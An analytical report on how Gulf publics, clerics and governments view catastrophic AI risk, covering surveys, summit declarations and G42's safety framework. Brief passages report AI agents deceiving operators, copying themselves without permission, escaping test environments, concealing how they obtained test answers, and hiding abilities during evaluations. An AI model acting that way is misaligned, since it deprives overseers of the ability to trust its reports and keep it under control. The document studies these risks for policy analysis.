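The claim that religion makes people in the Gulf calm about AI needs evidence that belief changes how they judge the danger. Researchers could look for this by asking the same people how religious they are, whether they trust God to prevent a catastrophe, and how likely they think one is, but no such survey of the Gulf seems to exist. The closest is a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, in which at least half of Muslims in nine of 23 countries expected the Mahdi, a redeemer who comes before the end of the world, to appear in their lifetimes. None of the 23 was a Gulf state, and Pew did not ask about AI. People who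 expect the world to end soon might in any case find Jacob Coxon's warning more believable.

There is little support for the claim in the texts either. Neither the academy's resolution nor the press accounts of the speeches by al-Issa and al-Tayeb present trust in God as a reason to ignore AI's dangers. Rashid, the most alarmed of the three Gulf columnists in September 2026, also argued most from religion. Her end-times reading shows that religious language can make extinction easier to talk about, even if it points readers towards a satanic plot. The Grand Imam's question about who will control AI, published in the same newspaper three months earlier, would have led more directly to something readers could try to answer.

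The best evidence on how Gulf religious authorities treat a deadly and uncertain risk comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars approved suspending communal prayers, including on Fridays, in Saudi mosques other than the two holiest. Later that year Saudi Arabia limited the hajj to at most 10,000 pilgrims, down from about 2.5 million in 2019. Officials and scholars across the Gulf told people that staying at home was a religious duty. These responses were not fatalistic, but a virus that was already killing people is much easier to believe in than a future AI system, and the scholars acted together with governments that had already decided to be cautious.

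Government policy may explain how religious institutions speak about AI better than doctrine does. Gulf governments want their citizens to adopt AI, and the official sermons call it a blessing. If the Saudi government became alarmed about loss of control, its Ministry of Islamic Affairs could send every preacher a new theme within a week, and the verse about stewardship would suit that theme too. A preacher who raised the subject on his own would have to answer to the same ministry.

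## Are people in the Gulf less worried about AI?

People in Saudi Arabia and the UAE use AI more than Americans or Germans do and trust it far more. They are also less likely to think its risks outweigh its benefits. But when researchers asked them about specific dangers, about three-quarters said they were concerned, a similar share to that in the United States. Those dangers were ones like hacking, job losses and misinformation, so none of these figures measures fear of catastrophe.

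### The surveys

The newest result comes from a poll by Edelman, an American public relations company. Among respondents in the UAE, 59% used AI to manage their health, compared with 35% worldwide, according to Gulf Today's *UAE residents have deep faith in nation's doctors, healthcare facilities and AI* (2026).

Edelman's annual Trust Barometer covers Saudi Arabia and the UAE. For the latest edition, Edelman (2026) interviewed about 1,200 people per country online in October and November 2025, mostly about their trust in institutions. Edelman (2025) ran a separate poll on AI, but only in Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States.

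Google and Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026) has results for the UAE but no other Gulf state. In the UAE, 32% of respondents said they knew "a lot" about AI tools, compared with 9% in Germany and 8% in the United States.

The fullest source is an older study by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, which the consulting firm KPMG helped to pay for. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, with a little over 1,000 in each. It covered Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman. The survey ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025, before Saudi Arabia launched Humain and the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, and more than a year and a half before the extinction warnings of September 2026.

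The table compares answers from four countries in the Melbourne study. The Emirati figures come mainly from KPMG's short summary for the UAE, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). KPMG published a matching summary for the United States.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who regularly use AI at work | over 80% | over 80% | 66% | 50% |
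| Willing to trust AI | 65% | 62% | 41% | 32% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 53% | 55% | 35% | 37% |
| Current safeguards are sufficient | 68% | 68% | 29% | 33% |
| Concerned about negative outcomes | 75% | 73% | 75% | 79% |

The German figure for concern leaves out people whom the researchers asked about generative AI, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

### Use, trust and excitement

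In the Gulf, use of AI and trust in it are both high. In Germany, by contrast, two-thirds of people use AI but only a third trust it, according to KPMG's *Between everyday life and concern* (2025). KPMG puts use at 97% in the UAE (*97 percent of UAE residents now use AI*, 2025) and 94% in Saudi Arabia. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* also reports that more than 80% of employees in both countries use AI at work, but this is probably not independent confirmation, since its worldwide figure of 58% is identical to the Melbourne team's.

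Gillespie and colleagues measured trust with seven questions, such as how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. They counted anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" as trusting. A person who would let a chatbot plan a holiday could therefore count as trusting AI, even if they thought the company behind it was reckless.

High trust in AI in the Gulf may also reflect high trust in institutions more than views about AI itself. Edelman's general trust index averages the share of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. The UAE scores 80 and Saudi Arabia 73, compared with 47 for the United States and 44 for Germany (Edelman, 2026). The UAE leads the United States by 33 points in general trust and 24 points in trust in AI. The corresponding leads for Saudi Arabia are 26 and 21 points. People in both countries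 seem to trust AI about as much as their trust in institutions would suggest.

Gulf residents are also more enthusiastic. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, respondents in the UAE felt more optimistic and excited than worried, while Americans felt more worried than optimistic or excited. Across the 17 emerging economies in the study, including both Gulf states, 82% of respondents felt at least moderately optimistic and 74% excited, but 56% also felt worried. Edelman (2025) found that 54% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and only 19% embraced it. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, an earlier Edelman survey found that far more people in Saudi Arabia accepted AI than resisted it.

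Excitement doesn't rule out fear, even of the worst outcomes. Many of the researchers who warn of extinction would have ticked both boxes.

### About as much concern as in America

Gillespie and colleagues asked people, "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI?" and listed thirteen outcomes. Average concern in both Gulf states was 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.4 in the United States and Germany. The share of people who were concerned ranged from 67% in China to 87% in Greece, a fairly narrow range, and the Gulf states were towards the lower end. With samples of about 1,000 people, chance could produce a gap of almost four percentage points between two countries.

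"Concerned" is a broad category here because it includes anyone who answered "to a moderate extent" or higher. The threshold was the same everywhere, so it can't explain why the Gulf and American figures are so close.

In Saudi Arabia, job loss was the greatest concern or tied for it, whereas in most countries people worried more about cyberattacks or losing human contact. This is consistent with what researchers have heard from citizens in the region, who are anxious about work. Half of the UAE respondents said they had experienced or observed negative effects of AI, compared with 39% of Americans, so Gulf residents' optimism doesn't seem to come from inexperience.

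The large difference is in how people weigh the risks against the benefits. The share who thought the risks were greater was 21% in Saudi Arabia and 25% in the UAE, compared with 45% in the United States. But the question began "For you personally". An engineer in Riyadh who uses AI every day might truthfully answer that it does her more good than harm and still think there is a one in twenty chance that it ends in disaster for everybody.

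Concern about climate change is also unusually low in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In the World Risk Poll, a survey for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, 46% of people in Saudi Arabia said climate change was not a threat, the highest share in the world. The UAE's 38% was the third highest, according to The National's *People in UAE more worried about road accidents than job losses* (2024). This could mean that people in the Gulf are calm about global dangers in general. But climate change is an awkward subject for an oil exporter, as AI risk is for a country betting on AI, so low concern about both could instead reflect loyalty to the national economy.

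### No figure for fear of catastrophe

None of these results comes from a question about human extinction or losing control of AI. The thirteen items on the Melbourne team's list are cyberattacks, loss of human contact, misinformation, loss of skills and dependency, loss of privacy or intellectual property, manipulation or harmful use, job loss, system failure, damage to human rights, inaccurate results, unequal access, environmental harm, and bias. Somebody may have asked Gulf residents about extinction in a survey that attracted little notice, but no such figure is available for comparison.

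Three items come close to describing catastrophic risk. "Manipulation or harmful use" could cover anything from a fake advertisement to a terrorist designing a virus with AI. "System failure" could mean a frozen phone or a power grid going down. "Deskilling and dependency", which concerned 82% of people worldwide, comes closest to a gradual loss of control.

The way people in the Gulf use AI at work suggests they have reason to worry about it. In the UAE, 72% of employees admitted relying on AI output without checking its accuracy, compared with 58% in the United States. The Saudi figure was 70%, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia leads in AI optimism, investment, and adoption*. Failing to check a memo is far less serious than losing control of a power grid run by AI, but both involve people who have stopped monitoring what the AI does.

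The answers are also less about AI as a whole than the headlines suggest. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The questions about trust, emotions and risks then referred to that subject. Only about 250 people in the UAE were asked how worried they felt about AI in general. The rest had just read a description of a content generator, a medical tool or a system for choosing employees, which was unlikely to make them think of extinction.

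In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the World Risk Poll asked more broadly whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Of 125,000 people in 121 countries, 39% chose help and 28% harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. An answer of "mostly harm" could mean that someone expected a catastrophe or that they expected to lose a job in a call centre.

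A useful survey would ask separately how likely people think AI is to escape human control, how bad that would be, and whether their own government should do anything about it. The last answer matters most for explaining the lack of debate, because someone may think the danger is real but expect the United States to deal with it.

### Who answers an online poll in Dubai

The UAE sample in the Melbourne study consisted mostly of educated professionals in early middle age. About 82% had a university degree, 71% were between 25 and 44, and 89% had a job. Two-thirds were men, which distorts the sample less because migration has given the UAE far more men than women. In the Saudi sample, 74% had a degree.

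Online panels often miss poorer people, and in the UAE they probably miss most construction workers, drivers and cleaners. Only about 2% of the UAE sample, or some twenty people, had left school before the upper secondary level. Respondents there could answer in Arabic or English, so a Bangladeshi builder who read neither could not have taken part. The sample's makeup also helps to explain its 97% figure for AI use, which is well above the share among all working-age people in the UAE.

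Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies included too many highly educated people. The differences between countries remained when they adjusted for age and education. This eases the concern about having too many graduates, but no adjustment can show what people who are barely in the sample think.

The people missing from the surveys are probably less trusting. Edelman found that trust in institutions was 20 points higher among people with high incomes than among those with low incomes in the UAE, and 21 points higher in Saudi Arabia. In the Melbourne study, better-paid people and graduates also trusted AI more. A survey that reached the labour camps outside Dubai would therefore probably find trust in AI below 65%, though it might also find many people who had never thought about the subject.

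The published profile of the sample doesn't give respondents' nationality, which is an even larger gap. KPMG calls them "Emiratis" in its summary for the UAE, but few residents are citizens, so most of those who were excited about AI may have been foreigners, such as Indians, Pakistanis, Filipinos or Britons.

Such a sample can tell us little about citizens. If a tenth of residents are citizens and the sample mirrors the population, 1,000 respondents include about 100 Emiratis. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50 is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of people asked, so for 100 Emiratis it is about 10 percentage points either way.

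| Group | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole UAE sample | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| Emiratis in it | 100 | ±10 points |
| Emiratis asked about AI in general | 25 | ±20 points |

If, for example, 75 of the 100 Emiratis surveyed said they were concerned, the true share among citizens could be anywhere from about 66% to 84%, a range that includes the results for nearly all of the 47 countries in the study. The real uncertainty is greater, because this range assumes a random sample and the study used a commercial online panel.

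The problem is less serious in Saudi Arabia, where citizens are a majority. Elsewhere, researchers can address it by sampling citizens and foreigners separately, as Qatar University's survey institute has done. Both groups' views matter, but the government would weigh a newspaper column by an Emirati differently from one by an Indian accountant.

### Agreement and caution

Several of the Gulf results look like what pollsters call acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts in front of them. In Saudi Arabia 60% agreed that AI regulation was needed, and in the UAE 57% did. Yet these were two of only four countries where a majority agreed that there was already too much regulation, so at least some respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can hold both views, but the combination is odd in countries whose AI rules are mostly voluntary.

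More people in the UAE (62%) and Saudi Arabia (56%) than in the United States (52%) agreed that they were concerned about AI-generated content or bots manipulating elections. This is strange because Saudi Arabia has no national elections, while the United States held a presidential election in the month the fieldwork began. Many respondents may have been thinking of elections in India or America, especially if they came from there. Others may have agreed with the statement regardless of what it said.

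If acquiescence is common, it inflates both trust and concern, because a person who likes to give strong answers can do so on either question. The question comparing AI's benefits with its risks is more informative because respondents have to choose one or call them equal. Gulf residents were clearly more positive than Americans on that question, so the equal levels of concern probably make the two publics look more alike than they are.

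Caution about criticising the state is harder to detect. The gap between the UAE and the United States was widest, at 39 points, when researchers asked whether existing rules and safeguards were sufficient, the question in the table that comes closest to asking whether the government is doing its job. One would expect this gap if people in the UAE were afraid to criticise the government, but also if they were satisfied with it. Only 41% of UAE respondents said they knew of any AI laws or policies in the country, so at least a quarter of the sample must have approved of the safeguards without knowing of any. Among Americans the figure was 11%, but far fewer of them thought the rules were good enough.

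Pollsters adapt to these limits. Edelman, for example, does not ask people in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, China or Thailand about their political leanings. People may also speak more freely about foreign threats than domestic ones. In Saudi Arabia, 63% told Edelman they worried that other countries were spreading disinformation to inflame divisions at home, up 19 points from 2021.

That suggests a way to measure caution about AI. A pollster could ask half of a Saudi sample whether OpenAI might lose control of its systems and the other half whether Humain might. OpenAI builds more powerful models, so some difference would be natural, and the pollster would need to run the same test on Saudis living abroad for comparison. If people in Riyadh trusted Humain more than OpenAI by a much wider margin than Saudis in London did, fear or loyalty would be the likely reason.

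### Calm readers or cheerful newspapers?

Lack of reader interest seems to be at most a partial explanation for why Gulf newspapers seldom cover AI risk. In the surveys, most readers think AI does more good than harm, but three-quarters are concerned about its dangers. The American public is no more concerned by this measure, yet in the content studies the share of AI stories that were negative was about twice as high in American outlets.

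The cause could also run the other way, with positive coverage making readers more positive about AI, but the effect would be uneven. People in the UAE were as concerned about AI's specific risks as Americans were, even though their press was more positive. The coverage therefore doesn't seem to have hidden the risks from them, though it may have persuaded them that the benefits are larger. But Nigerians and Indians, who have different governments and media, were at least as positive as Saudis and Emiratis. Many UAE residents presumably also follow news from their home countries, in other languages and from outlets that Emirati editors don't control.

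A third possibility is that trust in institutions produces both the optimism and the lack of debate. Gillespie and colleagues tested several possible influences on trust in AI and found the strongest link with confidence in the institutions and rules around it. The correlation between trust in AI and the belief that regulation is adequate was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They warn that a survey taken at a single time can't establish cause. But it would make sense for people who believe the government has AI under control to use it happily and not demand a debate about it.

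Press coverage may still affect what people think their neighbours believe. Riyadh Daily reported the Melbourne results under a headline about Saudi Arabia leading the world in AI optimism, and did not mention the 73% who were concerned until the third paragraph. A worried reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that hardly anyone else in the kingdom felt the same way, and kept quiet. An editor could have wrongly concluded from the same headline that there was no demand for stories about risk.

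The warnings of September 2026 are an unusual chance to test these explanations, because the coverage changed within days while governments and economies stayed much the same. Attitudes can change quickly: between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 72% to 55% in India and from 71% to 44% in Brazil. The Melbourne team has no figures for the Gulf from before the winter of 2024–25, but its results from that winter could serve as a baseline. The team could now ask the same questions in Riyadh and Dubai, along with one about extinction. If people who had read about Jacob Coxon were no more worried than people who hadn't, that would suggest the coverage had little effect on how worried people are.

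## What have Gulf governments signed and said abroad about AI danger?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have twice signed statements that AI could do severe or even catastrophic harm and that people might fail to control it. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar signed none of the four main declarations from the international AI summits. The warnings in those declarations were strongest in 2023 and 2024 and had disappeared by February 2026, a change that applied to all signatories, not just the Gulf states. In their own words, Gulf officials sound much calmer than the early declarations, and about as calm abroad as at home.

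### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only Gulf states among the 28 countries invited, and both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which refers to AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not choose.

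At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union adopted a leaders' declaration, but no Gulf state was among them. The next day, Saudi Arabia and the UAE joined a longer ministerial statement, which was more precise than anything agreed at Bletchley. Ministers described severe risks from models that could help people without state backing make chemical or biological weapons, and from models with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds for when such risks become severe. The invented agent that ran a Gulf city's desalination plants both deceived people and copied itself without permission, so two Gulf governments had therefore described that kind of failure in writing.

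The language on danger weakened in Paris in February 2025, when about sixty governments and organisations signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories praised the two earlier summits, but the risk they promised to keep working on was to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. The UAE was the only one of the six Gulf states on the list of signatories published at the close. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that the text contained too little on global governance and national security.

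A year later, in New Delhi, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman joined 87 other countries in endorsing a declaration that does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The section on "secure and trusted AI" comes closest to the subject of AI danger, with a remark that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects". Most of the text is about wider access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency.

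| Summit text | Gulf signatories | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Saudi Arabia, UAE | Named | Named, as "issues of control" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Saudi Arabia, UAE | "Severe risks", including from weapons | Named in detail |
| Paris, 2025 | UAE | Not named | Not named |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Oman | Not named | Not named |

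Gulf governments can't fairly be blamed for this, because the host government leads the drafting, and France and India both wanted summits about opportunity. Britain, which organised the Bletchley summit and runs one of the world's best-staffed AI testing institutes, also signed the weak text in New Delhi. A signature on either the strong text or the weak one therefore doesn't show how worried a government is about AI danger. All four texts are voluntary, and no signatory had to report on what it did afterwards.

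### What two Abu Dhabi developers promised

The companies' promises at Seoul were more demanding. Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including two from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models. Each company agreed to decide in advance which risks from its models would be intolerable, to test for them, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold.

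G42 published its framework in February 2025, on time. The first version set thresholds for two dangerous abilities, helping with biological attacks and carrying out cyberattacks. When a model approaches a threshold, G42 must apply matching levels of protection to its deployment and to the security of its weights. G42 must restrict the model's release if it can't reach the required deployment level, and pause further development if it can't reach the required security level. A board oversees the process, and its members include the company's head of technology risk and its general counsel.

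This is a serious document, and few companies of G42's size have one, but it contains a shortcut. G42 may presume that a model it trains is below the threshold, without testing it in depth, if the model scores lower on the relevant public tests than a foreign model that someone has already shown to be safely below the threshold. For a company behind the frontier, this usually saves money at little risk. The shortcut would fail with a model that hides its abilities during tests, and that possibility is a large part of why safety researchers worry about loss of control.

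Loss of control is the larger omission. The UAE's government joined a ministerial statement at Seoul that named evasion of human oversight. Nine months later, G42 set no threshold for it, and nothing required the company to. G42 left autonomous operation for a possible later version. The cyberattack threshold covers some cases, because an agent that breaks out of its test environment usually has to hack something to do so, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But the threshold would miss an agent whose operators had given it the permissions it needed.

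TII's record is weaker. At the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks of this kind, and TII was not among them. It kept releasing open models in the meantime. These were some way behind the most advanced models, so the danger was probably small, but a developer that gives its models away has a stronger reason than most to say in advance what it would refuse to release.

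Faisal Al Banai advises the UAE's president on advanced technology and runs the government council to which TII belongs. At the opening of an AI fair in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026, he dismissed talk of a slowdown as "blah, blah" and remarked that everyone was going full steam ahead, according to *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju* (Peljto, 2026), a report for the Serbian daily Danas. His description of the industry was hard to dispute, but TII had already signed a promise to stop in some circumstances, and a reporter there could have asked him what those circumstances were.

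### Experts and UN committees

Gulf governments also take part in the less publicized work between summits. Saudi Arabia nominated Fahad Albalawi, from SDAIA, and the UAE nominated Marwan Alserkal, from its ministry of cabinet affairs, to the panel that advised Yoshua Bengio on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Both worked for the state, as did many other countries' nominees, and they did not make public any views they had on the report's pages about loss of control.

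The UN set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its members included Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist who sat in the kingdom's appointed Shura Council. The body proposed an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, both of which the UN has since created. Al Olama spoke in July 2026 at the dialogue he had helped to design.

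Gulf states are missing from the more technical groups. In November 2024 ten members founded an international network of AI safety institutes, whose staff test models and compare methods. Kenya and Singapore joined, but no Gulf state did. The best-known private meetings of scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have mostly brought Chinese researchers together with North American and European ones. There is little evidence of Gulf engineers working with foreigners on how to keep AI systems under control, although the UAE could easily afford a safety institute.

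### Bahrain at the Security Council

The General Assembly elected Bahrain to the UN Security Council for 2026 and 2027, so a Gulf state had a seat when the Council discussed AI danger in September 2026. On 23 September France, which held the presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

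Bengio told the Council that frontier AI posed three major threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of biological weapons and of AI capabilities that exceed developers' ability to control them. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to verify what a model can do. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both speeches. Concentration of power is an awkward subject for a ruling family, but Bahrain could have backed the rest without harming its own interests.

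Bahrain's position that day got little attention compared with the executives and the quarrel between the great powers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Bahrain spoke more clearly in November, when its crown prince and prime minister, Salman bin Hamad, called for a single international framework to regulate, govern and develop AI. He was speaking at an online meeting called "AI and Security", Akhbar Al-Khaleej reported on 10 November. Kratsios had told the Council to avoid almost exactly this kind of framework, so the position is notable for a small state that hosts an American fleet.

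Two weeks later the Council met again to discuss how to settle conflicts as AI and drones change warfare. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Bahrain warned that armed groups and terrorist organisations were increasingly using AI to build up their military capabilities, Akhbar Al-Khaleej reported. Bahrain had good reason to raise this, since Iranian drones had damaged a data centre on its territory that year. Its warning was about misuse, and could be about catastrophe if it extended to biological weapons. But it focused on militants, whom a government can condemn without questioning its own purchases of AI.

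At the General Assembly that September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Days before the session, Guterres had called runaway AI one of three existential threats. A Gulf leader who spoke about the dangers of AI in New York would no longer have stood out, so it would be a mistake to read much into any single speech.

### What Omar Al Olama thinks

Al Olama has been the UAE's AI minister since 2017, when no other country had one. He speaks about the dangers of AI more often than any other Gulf official, and his statements from 2026 are fairly consistent.

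In July Al Olama addressed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The UN's news service had introduced the meeting by asking whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm" (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). On the opening day the UN's new scientific panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Al Olama told delegates that "tyrannical AI" could be avoided and that access to technology and infrastructure must have priority (Combs, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*, 2026). Many delegates from poorer countries would have agreed with him about access, but this priority also suits the UAE, which plans to sell computing power. Bahrain sent its transport and telecommunications minister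 to the same meeting, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad.

He gave his fullest answer to the extinction warnings on 8 October, in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC that the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reported in Arabic. He described the UAE's position as "cautious optimism". He thought the worldwide debate had taken a dangerous turn towards extreme pessimism, and he said the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop. Asked about the recent break-ins involving AI laboratories, he replied that people greatly exaggerated what the systems could do. He accepted that AI carried risks but ruled out doomsday scenarios.

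Al Olama then criticised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for calling themselves "labs", a criticism many safety researchers would support. He said the word makes them sound like non-profit institutions working for the public good, when they are businesses seeking revenue. He wanted people to argue less about whether the technology is dangerous and more about how to hold these companies to account.

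The two questions are hard to separate, because how strictly a government should supervise a company depends on how much damage its product could do. Al Olama added that the UAE already has forward-looking rules that keep technology from getting out of control without holding back innovation, and that no other country has anything like them. But the UAE's main AI texts are non-binding, and in Al Bayan's account he doesn't name the rules he meant.

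Six days later he sounded more worried. He called on the major powers to agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems, and the story's headline quoted him on the need to "minimise catastrophes" (Christou (2026), in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). The same day, another Emirati outlet reported him as saying that AI must earn trust, through oversight matched to the risk, before anyone gives it wider powers to make decisions (Ibrahim (2026), in *Omar Al Olama*).

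Al Olama's statements in the two weeks are consistent. In October 2026 he thought that AI in weapons could cause a catastrophe and that AI escaping from its developers would not. By telling a newspaper's readers why he finds doom far-fetched, the minister took part in the debate about loss of control. His demand that AI earn its powers step by step would have protected the invented city with the desalination plants if the city's utility had followed it. He directs his criticism at American companies and great powers, as the Gulf's columnists did in September.

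He has a reason unrelated to contracts for disliking the idea of slowing AI development. In earlier speeches he has often blamed the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing presses for centuries of lost ground in the Middle East. Historians dispute how far those restrictions went and how much they mattered. But someone who believes the story will see a pause in AI as repeating the same mistake, and an official can sincerely hold that view wherever he speaks.

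### Hosts in Riyadh, Geneva and Abu Dhabi

Gulf governments host international meetings on AI as well as attending them. Saudi Arabia hosted UNESCO's fourth global forum on the ethics of AI from 14 to 17 September 2026. On the second day, more than 60 ministers and international representatives met behind closed doors in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) then issued a joint statement calling for stronger international cooperation on AI ethics, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). ICAIRE is a Saudi centre, and its chairman, Abdullah Alghamdi, is also president of SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority, so he represented two of the three parties to the statement.

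Amodei had published his letter in favour of slowing down three days earlier, and Asharq Al-Awsat's English edition had run "New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity" the day before. Ministers from around the world were in Riyadh that week to discuss AI, and the host could have raised the warnings publicly, though the organisers had fixed the theme long before. "Ethics" is also UNESCO's usual word for its work on AI, much of which concerns bias, rights and inclusion.

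The UAE, which signed the warning about catastrophic harm at the first AI summit, will soon have more control over the summits' agenda. It will co-host the next one with Switzerland, in Geneva in 2027, and host the 2028 summit itself, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* (2026).

### What readers at home learned

Gulf newspapers reported the dangers discussed at the Security Council. Arab News, which the Saudi state ultimately controls, carried Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) on the day of the meeting. The next day it published its own explainer, Maktoum's *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* (2026), which set out the fear that future systems could improve themselves and escape human control. The explainer also reported that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in at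 first thought the agents were looking for answers to a difficult test, but the agents had found the answers within hours and then tried to conceal how they got them.

The New Delhi declaration contained no warning about catastrophic AI risk, so coverage of it had none to report. The National wrote about shared benefits, growth and the danger that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. It also reported that G42 had signed a preliminary agreement at the summit with Credo AI, an American company, to work on risk-monitoring tools and on countering bias.

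Al Jundi, the magazine of the UAE's defence ministry, made the text sound more cautious than it was. It reported in its headline that 86 nations were calling for "safe and trustworthy AI", and in its first sentence it quoted the text as "safe, robust and trustworthy". The signatories had written "secure, trustworthy and robust". The change may well come from a translation, because Arabic and French can each use one word for both "safe" and "secure". An editor trying to keep the idea of unsafe AI from Emirati readers would be unlikely to have added the word "safe".

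It is less clear whether Gulf newspapers reported the strongest clauses. None of the studies of Gulf coverage counted how many newspapers told their readers in November 2023 that their own government had just signed a warning about catastrophic harm. The archives are worth checking, because quoting a text the state has signed is much less risky for a journalist than quoting a dissident. If even the reports of the signing left out the warning, editors probably thought it unimportant.

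### Concern, chips or courtesy

Two Gulf governments have signed warnings about AI abroad, though few such warnings are heard at home. This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it might seem, because the alarming language came from British and Korean drafts, while Gulf officials' own words were calm. That doesn't explain why the two governments signed the drafts.

Gulf governments may have been concerned but preferred to leave the matter to specialists. States handle many dangers this way, including nuclear safety, and the public hears about them only when something goes wrong. G42's framework and the nominees to Bengio's panel fit this explanation. The lack of a safety institute and of a published framework from TII fits it badly, because a worried government with plenty of money would have bought some expertise by now.

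A more cynical explanation, which fits the timing, is that Gulf governments wanted American chips and good standing in Western discussions of AI safety could only help them get access. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, the United States announced wider licence requirements for exports of its best AI chips, which covered all six Gulf states. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included security assurances to the US and UAE governments. G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month later.

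The United States then changed its position. At the Paris summit the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that worrying about safety would not win the future. If Gulf governments were only saying what their supplier wanted to hear, they should have become less cautious after that, and Al Olama's refusal to slow down in October 2026 matches Donald Trump's own opposition to a slowdown. But this doesn't explain why the UAE signed the Paris statement that the United States rejected, or why Bahrain called for the kind of international framework that Kratsios had warned against. American officials also cared much more about keeping chips away from China than about loss of control, so signing at Bletchley can't have gained Gulf governments much.

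Status is a related but simpler motive. Being among the 28 countries at Bletchley marked Saudi Arabia and the UAE as AI powers, which could also bring them business. Days before the Paris summit, the UAE agreed to invest €30 billion to €50 billion in an AI campus in France. On 26 October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told a conference in Dubai that the UAE could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy, according to Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*. A country with that ambition has good reason to attend any AI summit it is invited to, regardless of what the summit's text contains.

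The most mundane explanation is diplomatic courtesy. A delegation at a summit signs the host's text unless it harms its country's interests, and none of these four texts did. This would explain why the UAE signed all of them, though some expressed much more alarm about AI than others. It would explain the signatures of many European states equally well.

All of these motives could have operated at once, and the signatures don't show which ones did. Actions that required a sacrifice would be better evidence, such as G42 delaying a model or restricting its release under its own framework, or TII holding back a Falcon model after a bad test. The minutes of G42's governance board would show whether G42 has ever done this. It would also help to know whether the Stargate UAE contracts give anyone the power to cut off a dangerous model. Negotiating drafts would be useful too, since a delegation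 that unsuccessfully asked India to keep the language about catastrophic harm was more worried than one that didn't notice its removal.

The easiest evidence to gather will be how the UAE uses its position as co-host in Geneva and host in 2028, when it will help decide what the draft says before anyone else sees it. Putting loss of control back into the text would annoy an American government that dislikes such language, and might delay the shipments the Abu Dhabi campus depends on. If the UAE did so despite these risks, it would be hard to argue that it was signing out of politeness.

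## Who in the Gulf raises catastrophic AI risk?

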